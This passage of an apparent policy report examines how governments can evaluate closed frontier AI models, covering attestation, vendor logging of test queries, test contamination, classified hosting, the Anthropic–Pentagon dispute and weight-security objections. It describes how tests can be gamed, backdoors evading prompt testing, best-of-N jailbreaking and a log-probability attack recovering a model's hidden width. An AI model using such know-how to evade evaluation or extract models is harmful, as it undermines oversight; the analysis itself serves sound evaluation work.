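Generating these proofs takes too long for ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and another that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At the second system's rate, with one pass per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days. A single-letter answer would take about 13 minutes, so occasional spot checks on small models are conceivable. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered the computation prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters, and frontier models are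 larger than that.

A proof also covers only the computation it describes. If the vendor keeps part of the input secret, that part could contain a hidden instruction, and the proof would still be valid.

### The filters and prompts around the model

A service can behave differently from the model that was tested even when it runs the same weights. The hidden safeguard in the first version of Fable 5 altered some answers but left the original weights untouched, so a hash of the weights would have matched. Recomputing a sample of answers from the original prompts and weights should have revealed a mismatch, if the sample had included any of the few requests affected.

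| What differs | Log-probability tracking | Attestation of the weights | Recomputing random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoint | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Compressed weights | Probably catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| System prompt | Catches it if the prompt applies to the test query | Misses it, unless the hash covers the prompt | Catches it |
| Filters | Mostly misses it | Misses it, unless the hash covers the filters | Misses it when a filter blocks the whole answer |
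| Routing to a smaller model | Catches it only if the test query goes there | Misses it, unless the enclave signs every answer | Catches it if the sample is large enough |
| Serving fault | Catches it if it affects the first token | Misses it | Usually catches it |

Attestation can miss serving faults even when the hash covers all the software. If someone approves a program that contains a compiler bug, like the one that affected Claude Haiku 3.5, the hardware will correctly report that the approved program is running. Recomputing answers with separate software is more likely to reveal the fault.

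The vendor could put the filters and the system prompt inside the enclave and include them in the hash. Bicakci's design does this for the prompt template, and he describes a Microsoft service whose published policy specifies the approved model, software and system prompt. But vendors revise their filters often and for good reasons. Anthropic, for example, has changed Fable 5's filters since launch to reduce false alarms. Each revision would produce a new hash, so the agency would know that the filters had changed but not whether they had become weaker.

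To check whether the filters still block as many harmful requests, the agency has to send such requests through an ordinary account again and count how many get through. Detecting a fall in the blocking rate from 99% to 97% would take about 760 requests before the change and 760 after it, calculated the same way as for the 60% and 50% success rates. That many harmful requests could easily trigger the vendor's restrictions on the account, so the agency would need an exemption from them that leaves the filters on.

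## What the vendor learns from the evaluator's queries

An agency that tests a vendor's filters by sending 1,500 harmful requests also gives the vendor 1,500 examples of what the agency worries about. Every ordinary API test has this problem, because the vendor's machines must process a question to answer it. How much it matters depends on what the vendor keeps, who can read it and what the questions were.

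### What the vendor can record

Suppose a model is trying to break into a copy of a government network, hosted on the agency's own computers. Each request to the vendor's API includes the results of the model's earlier commands. By the end, the vendor has received the scaffold's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, and every command and its result, including the contents of any file the model opened. The vendor also knows which account sent the requests, when it sent them, and which ones set off abuse monitoring. The agency keeps the answer key, but the vendor can often tell from the transcript whether an exploit worked.

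The vendor can also learn from the pattern of requests. If the agency runs one task a thousand times and the others ten times each, the vendor can guess which result matters most. The format requested for answers can also be revealing. A field called "minimum quantity of precursor", for example, would reveal the subject of the test. OpenAI classes a "structured output schema", the list of fields a customer wants filled in, as system data rather than customer content, so its regional storage rules don't cover it.

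A vendor can restrict logging, retention, human review or training without restricting the other three. Under Microsoft's "modified abuse monitoring", software may check prompts as they arrive, but Microsoft doesn't store them for its staff to read. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all say they don't train models on business customers' data without permission, but that commitment doesn't rule out someone reading an agency's queries.

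### The companies' terms

The terms in the table come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Microsoft's are from May 2026 and the others from November. All are standard terms, which a government testing agreement may replace.

| Service | Prompts and answers the vendor stores by default | How a customer can reduce this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse logs, for up to 30 days | Zero retention, if OpenAI approves |
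| Anthropic's API, most models | None, apart from features that need storage and flagged content | Zero retention by agreement, which still excludes flagged content |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 | Everything, for at least 30 days | Zero retention only with Anthropic's express permission |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Prompts that look suspicious, for up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement exempts the customer |
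| Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Potentially everything, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | A master agreement rules out human review but not logging |
| Fable, Mythos and recent GPT models on Google Cloud | Everything, for up to 30 days | Zero retention for some models, if the model's developer approves |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud | Samples, when monitoring detects possible abuse | Modified abuse monitoring, if Microsoft approves |

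Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It applies on every platform that offers the models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. No employee can read the stored conversations by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that a small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

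The vendor may well keep the most sensitive part of a government's test the longest, because a test for dangerous abilities consists largely of prompts and answers that a classifier ought to flag. Anthropic may keep flagged prompts and answers for up to two years, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements. In November 2025, it was keeping the classifiers' scores for up to seven years.

Some large customers disliked the new rule. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. In August, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. Software looks for patterns across many requests while the content stays either in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero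 Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text behind it. OpenAI now lists the system as an option for API customers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system on 1 September. The system sends alerts to the customer's staff and doesn't require review by Anthropic staff. Until it is ready, Anthropic is offering eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for internal business use. The offer doesn't include the Mythos models, whose lifted safeguards make them more useful for testing dangerous abilities.

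OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then store their content in encrypted form, which nobody reads unless the law requires it. Only for severe risks may its staff also read what the classifiers flag.

Testers' queries can be logged more because they have more access. On Google Cloud, Claude Opus 4.7 is normally exempt from the special logging rules, but Google logs every prompt and response if a customer uses it under Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity work. Tools designed for testing can also increase data retention. OpenAI stores the data in its hosted evaluation service until the customer deletes it, even if the customer has zero retention elsewhere. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, a natural way to send thousands of test questions, for 29 days.

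Buying through a cloud company changes who receives the data. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own systems and doesn't make customers' prompts available to OpenAI. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though, AWS requires customers to turn on data sharing with the model's provider, and Google Cloud requires them to share data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic says that data retained on these two platforms stays there. That is compatible with the sharing requirements if Anthropic's monitoring examines the data in place, but an agency would want its contract to say so.

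Government versions don't necessarily have stricter retention rules. FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, deals with security. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the government product has the same retention policies as ChatGPT Enterprise. Anthropic offers Claude for Government at FedRAMP's "High" level, and its 30-day rule presumably applies there too if the agency uses a Fable model. As of July 2025, however, Microsoft had switched off some abuse monitoring in its government cloud, offered no OpenAI features there that stored customer data, and made agencies responsible for detecting misuse.

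A court can override any of these promises. In May 2025, a judge in *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ordinary API customers, including those who had relied on deletion after 30 days, but not those with zero retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September. An agency that holds the monitoring data in its own cloud account would at least receive such an order itself and could contest it.

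### When test items leak

If a developer trains a model on the questions in a test, the model can score well by memorizing the answers. The vendors' terms prohibit training on queries from business accounts, so this would happen only through a mistake, a breach of contract, or a contractor running the questions through an account with weaker terms. Only models trained after the leak can be affected, so this kind of contamination is a risk for later models but not for the first model evaluated on a new test.

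The risk can differ between vendors, as with CAISI's private benchmark PortBench. CAISI ran the Chinese open-weight models on its own servers, so developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek never received the questions. If it queried Claude Opus 4.6 through an API, as it did other American models, the questions passed through a vendor's systems, and only contract terms would keep them private from Anthropic. Any leak would make later American models look further ahead of Chinese ones than they are.

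An agency can check for leaks by writing fresh items and comparing them with the exposed ones. The fresh items may happen to be harder, so it also needs a model trained before the exposure. If E is a model's score on exposed items and F its score on fresh ones, then

inflation = (E_new − F_new) − (E_old − F_old)

Suppose the new model scores 70% on exposed items and 60% on fresh ones, and the old model scores 50% and 46%. The inflation is 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points. With 200 items in each set, the standard error is about

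√((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.54) / 200) ≈ 0.069

or 6.9 points, so the 6 points could easily be chance. The agency would need a little over 1,000 items in each set to be reasonably sure. The true error is usually smaller, since both models attempt the same items and tend to find the same ones hard. But few agencies could write even 200 fresh exploit-development tasks, and each one is exposed as soon as the agency uses it. The method also assumes that the fresh items are harder by the same margin for both models.

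If the API returns log-probabilities for supplied text, the agency can also try membership inference, which Tlaie and Farrell list among grey-box techniques. It tests whether a particular text was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model assigns a much higher probability to a question's exact wording than to a paraphrase. The test needs few items, but it would probably not detect that a developer had trained on paraphrases.

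### Tuning for the test

A vendor can benefit from seeing a test without training on any of its questions. Suppose an agency asks forty questions about one toxin and the vendor's staff notice. They add a filter rule that blocks questions about that toxin, and the service scores much higher on the next test. Questions about a closely related toxin might still get through. The vendor may have acted in good faith, and the service is a little safer, but the new score overstates the improvement in safety.

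A vendor's promise not to train on customer data doesn't clearly prevent it from using an evaluator's queries to block dangerous questions. Google Cloud says it uses the logs of its frontier models only to ensure safe use and compliance with its agreements, but blocking a dangerous question arguably counts as ensuring safe use. Brundage and colleagues recommend protecting audit criteria against gaming, which is hard to do when the company under audit receives every question.

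The vendor could also treat the tester's account differently, by sending its queries to another model or watching it more closely. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Google Cloud says its staff may contact a customer about flagged prompts and suspend the account if the behaviour continues. An agency might then have to explain its test to keep its access.

### What the questions reveal

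Individually harmless questions can reveal a plan when someone reads them together. OpenAI uses this to argue for monitoring across requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example in which several queries each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Similarly, someone who read a year of an evaluator's queries could probably reconstruct much of the agency's testing programme, including what it had decided not to test.

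In cybersecurity, if an intelligence agency tested a model on an unpatched flaw that only the agency knew about, the prompt would disclose the flaw to the vendor. ExploitBench reveals very little because it uses flaws that are already public and patched. In biology, the questions would show which pathogens officials worry about and which steps they think are hardest for an attacker. In nuclear evaluations, a well-informed question can itself be classified, because it shows which design problem its author knows to be important.

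Even if the vendor is trustworthy, the evaluator's queries could reach a dishonest employee, an intruder or an opponent in a lawsuit. Foreign evaluators have a further problem, because an American vendor has to obey American courts. OpenAI lets British customers store API data in the UK but doesn't offer to process it only there.

Systems like Private Safety Processing reduce what the vendor sees but do not hide everything. If a government account produced 400 severe biology alerts in one month, the vendor would know roughly what the agency was testing.

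### Why vendors want the logs

Some attacks cannot be detected from any single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. It adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic. This also applies to government testing accounts, especially those with the filters switched off. Microsoft acknowledges that its abuse detection may be less accurate without human review.

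A vendor has to know about a weakness before it can fix it, and logs also help it reproduce the finding. The agency can save its own prompts and answers, but only the vendor knows which server and software version handled a request.

The case for monitoring is strong, but monitoring doesn't require the vendor to keep readable copies of a known government team's questions. Alerts about a stolen account could go to the agency. To help the vendor repair failures, the agency could finish scoring, then disclose the failures it chose and keep back some similar items to test whether the repair generalizes.

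### Partial remedies

For classified subjects, the agency can replace the real questions with unclassified proxies that need similar skills. The WMDP-Bio questions used in the unlearning experiments are an example. A proxy is useful only if the agency knows how scores on it relate to scores on the real questions. It could find out by running both sets on open-weight models inside its own network and fitting a line:

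y = a + b · x

where x is a model's score on the proxies and y its score on the classified questions. Suppose the fit gives y = 5 + 0.8x, in percentage points, and a closed model scores 70 on the proxies. The agency would then estimate 61 on the classified questions without ever sending them to the vendor.

The estimate is least reliable for the best closed models, where the agency needs it most. These models are ahead of the open-weight ones, so the agency has to extrapolate beyond its data. The relationship also may not hold if a vendor has removed knowledge of the proxy subjects from its model but not knowledge of the real ones.

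Using separate accounts would make it harder for the vendor to connect the tests with each other or with the agency. But special access, such as to a helpful-only model, usually comes with an identified account. Anthropic says that effective monitoring has to correlate activity across accounts, and a vendor that does this might link the agency's accounts or mistake them for a coordinated attack. Separate accounts therefore work best for checks that should look like ordinary use.

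A testing contract could limit how long the vendor keeps each kind of record, including alerts and classifier scores, and name the people who may read them. It could also bar the vendor from using test items to adjust filters or train models, protect the account from automatic suspension, and require notice of any legal demand for the logs. Anthropic has negotiated exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies, so special terms are possible. Compliance is harder to check. Microsoft, for example, shows customers a "ContentLogging" setting that is "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This would reveal an administrative mistake, but the agency still has to trust Microsoft's report of the setting.

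The surest way to keep the questions from the vendor is to run the test on machines it cannot monitor, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. The vendor of a closed model would have to agree to host it inside a government network or in an enclave that hides the questions.

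## Testing models hosted on classified government clouds

The US government already runs some closed models on classified networks, where the vendor can't see what anyone asks. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to allow this. Running a model there solves most of the problem of revealing queries, but whether testers can fine-tune it or read its activations still depends on the contract and the software on the machines.

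Much of the public evidence comes from a lawsuit. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude. Both sides then had to tell judges who controls a model once the military is running it. The most detailed account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

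### Who controls what

The government certifies cloud services by the kind of data they may hold. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, approved Claude for FedRAMP High and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. These are the highest certifications for unclassified data, including "controlled unclassified" data, which still needs protection. They don't cover secret or top-secret data, which the government keeps on separate networks. Companies also need a clearance to support classified projects, and the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top-secret clearance.

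A classified deployment usually involves three parties: the developer that trained the model, an operator that runs the machines, and the agency that uses the model. In November 2024 Anthropic partnered with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a defence software company, to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, according to Open's *The Claude War*. Palantir's Maven Smart System used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. According to AIChief's summary of a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, Claude runs on an "air-gapped" system, which has no connection to outside networks. The government secures the system and a contractor manages it.

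| Question | Developer | Operator | Government customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the deployed weights? | No access to the deployed copy, though it keeps its own | Probably | Depends on the contract |
| Who can see prompts and logs? | No | Probably | Probably |
| Who installs a new version? | Supplies it but can't install it | Tests it, and may do the technical work | Tests it, approves it and has it installed |
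| Who can switch the model off? | No, but it can stop supplying new versions | Yes | Yes |

The developer's column describes Anthropic and rests on evidence that the government did not rebut. The other two columns are partly inferred. A machine must load a model's weights to run it, so whoever administers the machine can generally copy them, unless the hardware prevents it, and can record whatever passes through. The division may differ for other vendors' models. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels vary between the Pentagon's systems.

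A customer can switch a model off quickly. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, GSA immediately suspended Claude on USAi, its platform for other agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders called for firewall blocks.

### What the testers get

Pentagon staff and the cloud providers test each new Claude model before the Pentagon deploys it. They send prompts that imitate real uses and compare the answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise the tests, and only responds to feedback and requests. This account comes from the undisputed facts in the court's order, which don't mention activations or fine-tuning. The weights were on machines that the government secured, but the tests described would have worked equally well through a commercial API.

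An agency has only black-box access to a model in its own data centre unless it negotiated for more. The operator normally installs software that takes in text and returns text, and gives the agency an endpoint, an address to which it can send requests. Getting activations would require different software that records them, and fine-tuning would require training code and a lot of spare memory. The developer might also have to supply technical details of the model, and the licence would have to permit the work.

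Government hosting can provide less access than an ordinary commercial account. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's unclassified platform for commercial models. In September an official told Vincent that the platform had no API access and that the official couldn't build agents on it. A tester with only a chat window couldn't practically run ExploitBench, which needs a scaffold.

In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The Pentagon had by then been using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, for about a year. The judge noted that the record didn't explain why testing before deployment would fail to find such biases. The Pentagon could reasonably have argued that prompts alone have almost no chance of finding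 a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger. But that argument applies to every closed model, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, and acting Attorney General Todd Blanche later used similar words, as quoted by MeriTalk. Both were talking about permission to use the models without the vendor's restrictions, which an agency could have without being able to read the models' activations. Similarly, NIST's agreements with developers support tests in classified environments, but that alone doesn't establish that testers have weight-level access.

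Classified hosting helps with confidentiality. Claude Gov includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts but can't block or change anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts. An agency could therefore ask the model about an unpatched flaw without disclosing it to Anthropic. The agency would still have to trust the operator, whose staff may be able to read the logs.

Hosting also makes it easier to check that the model in service is the one that was tested. The operator can hash the delivered files and compare the hashes with those of the files it loads later, without relying on the vendor's word. This requires read access to the files but no understanding of their contents.

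The drawback is that the vendor loses its logs, so the operator or the agency has to take over the monitoring. The agency also has to decide how much of a failed test it can describe to the vendor's staff.

### Claude Gov is a different product

Commercial Claude has three layers of protection: its training, filters that can step in when they detect harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has some of the same training, a monitor that can't step in, and a more permissive policy. By January 2026 that policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the ban and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

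A problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows why it matters which version is tested. The CDC was using the commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A test of Claude Gov could easily have missed those refusals. Likewise, testing the commercial model's refusals provides very little evidence of what Claude Gov would do for a dishonest staff member with an account.

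An agency therefore has to repeat at least some tests when the two versions differ. It can save effort by giving both versions the same items and looking at the disagreements. Suppose that of n items, b succeed only on the government version and c only on the commercial one. The difference in success rates is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 400 items, b = 30 and c = 14, the difference is 4 percentage points and the standard error is 1.6 points, so the difference is probably real. With two separate sets of 400 items and success rates near 60%, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, and a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

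The agency can use only unclassified items in this comparison, because it can't send classified ones to the commercial service. If the versions differ on these items, the agency has good reason to repeat the rest of its tests on the government version. If they agree, they might still differ on classified subjects, where an agency would most want custom training to change the model.

### What the two sides told the courts

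The negotiations broke down because the Pentagon wanted the contract to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, he designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

Michael's memo said that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". It also warned of "drift", in which the model might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Michael also distrusted Anthropic because of a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, the company expected the Pentagon to call it in real time for exceptions to its bans, and because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case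 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Michael as writing that the executive's question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

Anthropic denied having the power that Michael described. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as saying, "Anthropic has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working." A deployed model is a fixed set of numbers, so it can't change on its own. Anthropic can't log in to change it or shut it down, or send it an update as a software company would. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it.

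The government never rebutted this evidence. It instead told the district court that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously" alter a model before delivering it. Anthropic is able to do this, because it has complete control of each version of a model until delivery and none afterwards. But the same is true of every developer of a closed model, and the judge pointed out that many defence IT vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update.

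The district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the first law, section 3252, covers only the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and found no basis for suspecting Anthropic of that. It also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public statements. The government's own conduct gave some support to the court's doubts about the Pentagon's fears. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and news outlets reported in April that the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

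On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority read the act as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Its reasoning didn't depend on a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version and the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" here implies deliberate subversion and deception, and that the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

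The two courts disagree much less about the technology than the results suggest. The district court focused mostly on whether Anthropic would tamper with a model, and the appeals court on Anthropic's influence over the models the Pentagon will need next. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under the narrower law.

The second designation remains in force, so Claude is excluded from Pentagon contracts. Defence contractors can't use it in their work for the Pentagon but can use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases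 since 2018.

The vendor influences the model through each new version it delivers, so delivery is the time to run the most thorough tests. A government host has an advantage in running them because it can keep the old version and compare its activations with those of the new one. The agency would need only the right to make that comparison and the software to do it.

### What classified testing costs

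Both the vendor and the testers need clearances before testing can begin. If vetting takes as long as Anthropic's did, a vendor could release several generations of models before the process ends. Few people can run a good fine-tuning attack or train a probe, and fewer still have clearances, so an agency might negotiate for access to a model's activations and then have nobody on the classified network who can use them.

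Computing power is harder to add on a closed network because testers can't temporarily rent more chips elsewhere. The simulated network attack that the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3 allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. If testers had enough computing power for 2,000 tokens a second, ten attempts could take nearly six days and a thousand could take 19 months. On a shared system, testers would also compete with military users for the same chips.

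Approval takes time, so classified users are likely to be running older models than the public. Testing adds to the delay, but a shorter test is more likely to miss something. The agency could do most of its testing on the unclassified version while approval is under way, and use the classified network only for test items that can't be run elsewhere. This works only if the vendor offers an unclassified version close enough to the classified one.

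Replacing a model takes even longer. Anthropic's complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, described Claude as reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. In March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. According to 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), the Pentagon stopped using Claude around the start of October, later than planned because so many systems contained it.

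Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and the Pentagon now uses several. This protects it against losing a vendor but requires more testing. If four vendors each deliver a new version every two months, the Pentagon has 24 versions a year to evaluate. At three weeks each, testing them would take 72 weeks of work, so the Pentagon would need at least two full teams or much shorter tests.

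Testing models' nuclear knowledge needs this scarce capacity most, since even the questions can be classified. It also depends on the Energy Department, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy its models at the National Laboratories, where much of the country's nuclear expertise is. After Trump's order, which arose from a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons, the NNSA told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models, and sent the company stop-work orders. The district court's order doesn't specify what the work was, but any evaluation of Claude's nuclear knowledge under those contracts would have had to stop.

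## Vendors' security and trade-secret objections

Vendors give several reasons for refusing evaluators deeper access to their models. Some are objections to handing over a copy of the weights. Others apply almost as well to API testing, which vendors already allow.

| Objection | Queries through an API | Operations on weights the vendor keeps | A copy held by the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves could take the weights | Barely applies | Applies if the interface is badly built | Applies fully |
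| Outputs reveal the model's design or let others imitate it | Applies | Applies more | Applies fully |
| Evaluators could leak the company's methods | Applies a little | Applies most if they work on the premises | Applies to the architecture, less to training |
| The model could do harm during a test | Applies when the filters are off | Applies | Applies, and the vendor can't cut the model off |
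| Testing costs money and delays releases | Applies | Applies more, at least at first | Applies |
| The government gains power over a supplier | Applies | Applies | Applies most |

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, and the vendor can't recall it, so every extra copy adds another target. Evaluators also tend to need unreleased versions without refusals, which are the ones a thief would most want, although a thief who stole the weights of a released version could usually train the refusals out.

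Suppose that thieves have a probability p of stealing the weights from the vendor in a given year and q of stealing them from a government site, and that the two are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

P(theft) = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If p is 5% and q is 1%, the government's copy raises the total risk from 5% to just under 6%. If ten governments each hold a copy for the year, the total is about 14%. One well-guarded copy adds little risk, but a vendor has good reason to fear the precedent. Keeping the copy for 30 days instead of a year would cut the added risk to less than a tenth of a percentage point, though the vendor would have to trust the government's statement that it had deleted the copy.

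Outsiders can't put real numbers on p and q. A 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, supplied the usual vocabulary for discussing weight security. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explains that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a priority target of a hostile state. The speaker adds that companies don't state their levels publicly, and that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A vendor that keeps weights this way can't easily argue that a government copy would be the weak point.

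No existing facility seems to meet Level 5 yet. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision, and in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level.

Security at government sites varies at least as much as it does at companies. A classified network with no outside connection is probably harder to steal from remotely than a commercial data centre, but hostile states try hardest to get into classified networks, and the operator's staff may be able to copy files. CAISI's cloud servers were adequate for GLM-5.2, which anyone could download. Such a small centre would find it much harder to justify putting an unreleased frontier model on them.

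The best reply to the theft objection is that vendors already accept this risk for business reasons. Anthropic's models run on several companies' clouds, and Claude has run on classified government networks that Anthropic can't log in to. An agency could read activations on one of those machines without moving the weights. In other cases, the risk of theft is a sound reason to withhold the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing to run a probe or a fine-tuning job on the vendor's own machines.

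### What outputs give away

Vendors also worry that evaluators could reconstruct parts of a model from the numbers an interface returns. The last layer of a language model takes a list h of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden width, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W · h

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and d is 12,288. Each list of scores has 100,000 entries, but the lists can vary in only 12,288 independent ways. Someone who collects complete lists from different prompts will find that, after about 12,288 of them, each new list is just a combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals the hidden width. (Log-probabilities differ from the scores by one constant per reply, which adds at most one to the count.) The same data also reveal the last layer, except that an unknown matrix G mixes its columns:

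W′ = W · G

Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 work by Carlini and colleagues as evidence that evaluators who can see log-probabilities could work out a model's size and details of its architecture.

This leak is real but small. The last layer in the example has about 1.2 billion parameters, or 0.1% of a trillion-parameter model, and the attack doesn't reach the layers below it. A vendor can prevent the attack by returning no log-probabilities, as many services do, but that also prevents useful tests. A better compromise is to return the log-probability only of a token the tester names, which makes the attack much slower. Finding the width would then take about 150 million separate values (12,300 tokens after each of 12,300 prompts), and a vendor would notice that many requests from a government account.

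Sharing a model's activations reveals its width, because the width is the length of each activation vector. A vendor that considers the width secret can run the tester's probe itself and return only the score.

Distillation is a bigger commercial threat. A rival collects a model's answers to many prompts and fine-tunes its own model on them to answer as the original would. Goyal and colleagues point out that ordinary API access is enough for this, as well as for extracting training data and finding jailbreaks. Deeper access helps somewhat, because full log-probabilities show how likely the model was to choose other tokens, and the raw chain of thought shows how it reached the answer.

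An evaluator's transcripts would therefore be valuable to a rival. Ten attempts at the simulated network attack used to test Kimi K3 could produce up to a billion tokens of expert hacking work. The agency should guard its transcripts, and its contract should forbid anyone from training on them. But a rival who wanted to distil a model would more likely use customer accounts under false names than a government account where the vendor can log every query, so refusing log-probabilities to government testers would do very little to prevent distillation.

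### Evaluators who learn a company's methods

An outside team might learn how one company trains its models and then test a competitor's. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could unintentionally pass on such knowledge. This risk is hard to avoid because most experienced evaluators work with several developers.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) suggests that know-how is harder to protect than weights. It lists 44 ways to attack that know-how, in nine categories, and notes that some valuable methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A training technique can fit in one sentence, which an evaluator can remember without copying anything. Weights take longer to steal because the files are so large. Kimi K3's take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take about 31 hours,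 during which an alarm might go off.

The arrangement that best protects the weights may put trade secrets at greater risk. An evaluator who works in the developer's office can't easily take a copy of the model, but might overhear how the next one will be trained. A government team with a sealed copy would learn the architecture but might learn nothing about the training methods. Vendors can reduce this conflict by giving evaluators only the access and information the test requires. For example, a fine-tuning attack doesn't require the original training recipe, although the 2025 auditing game showed that training data can help greatly in a search for hidden objectives.

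Companies have shared sensitive material with a government when they wanted to. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Anthropic shared transcripts after an accident during testing in July 2026. They agreed that a small group at each organisation could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. They also arranged to share transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator.

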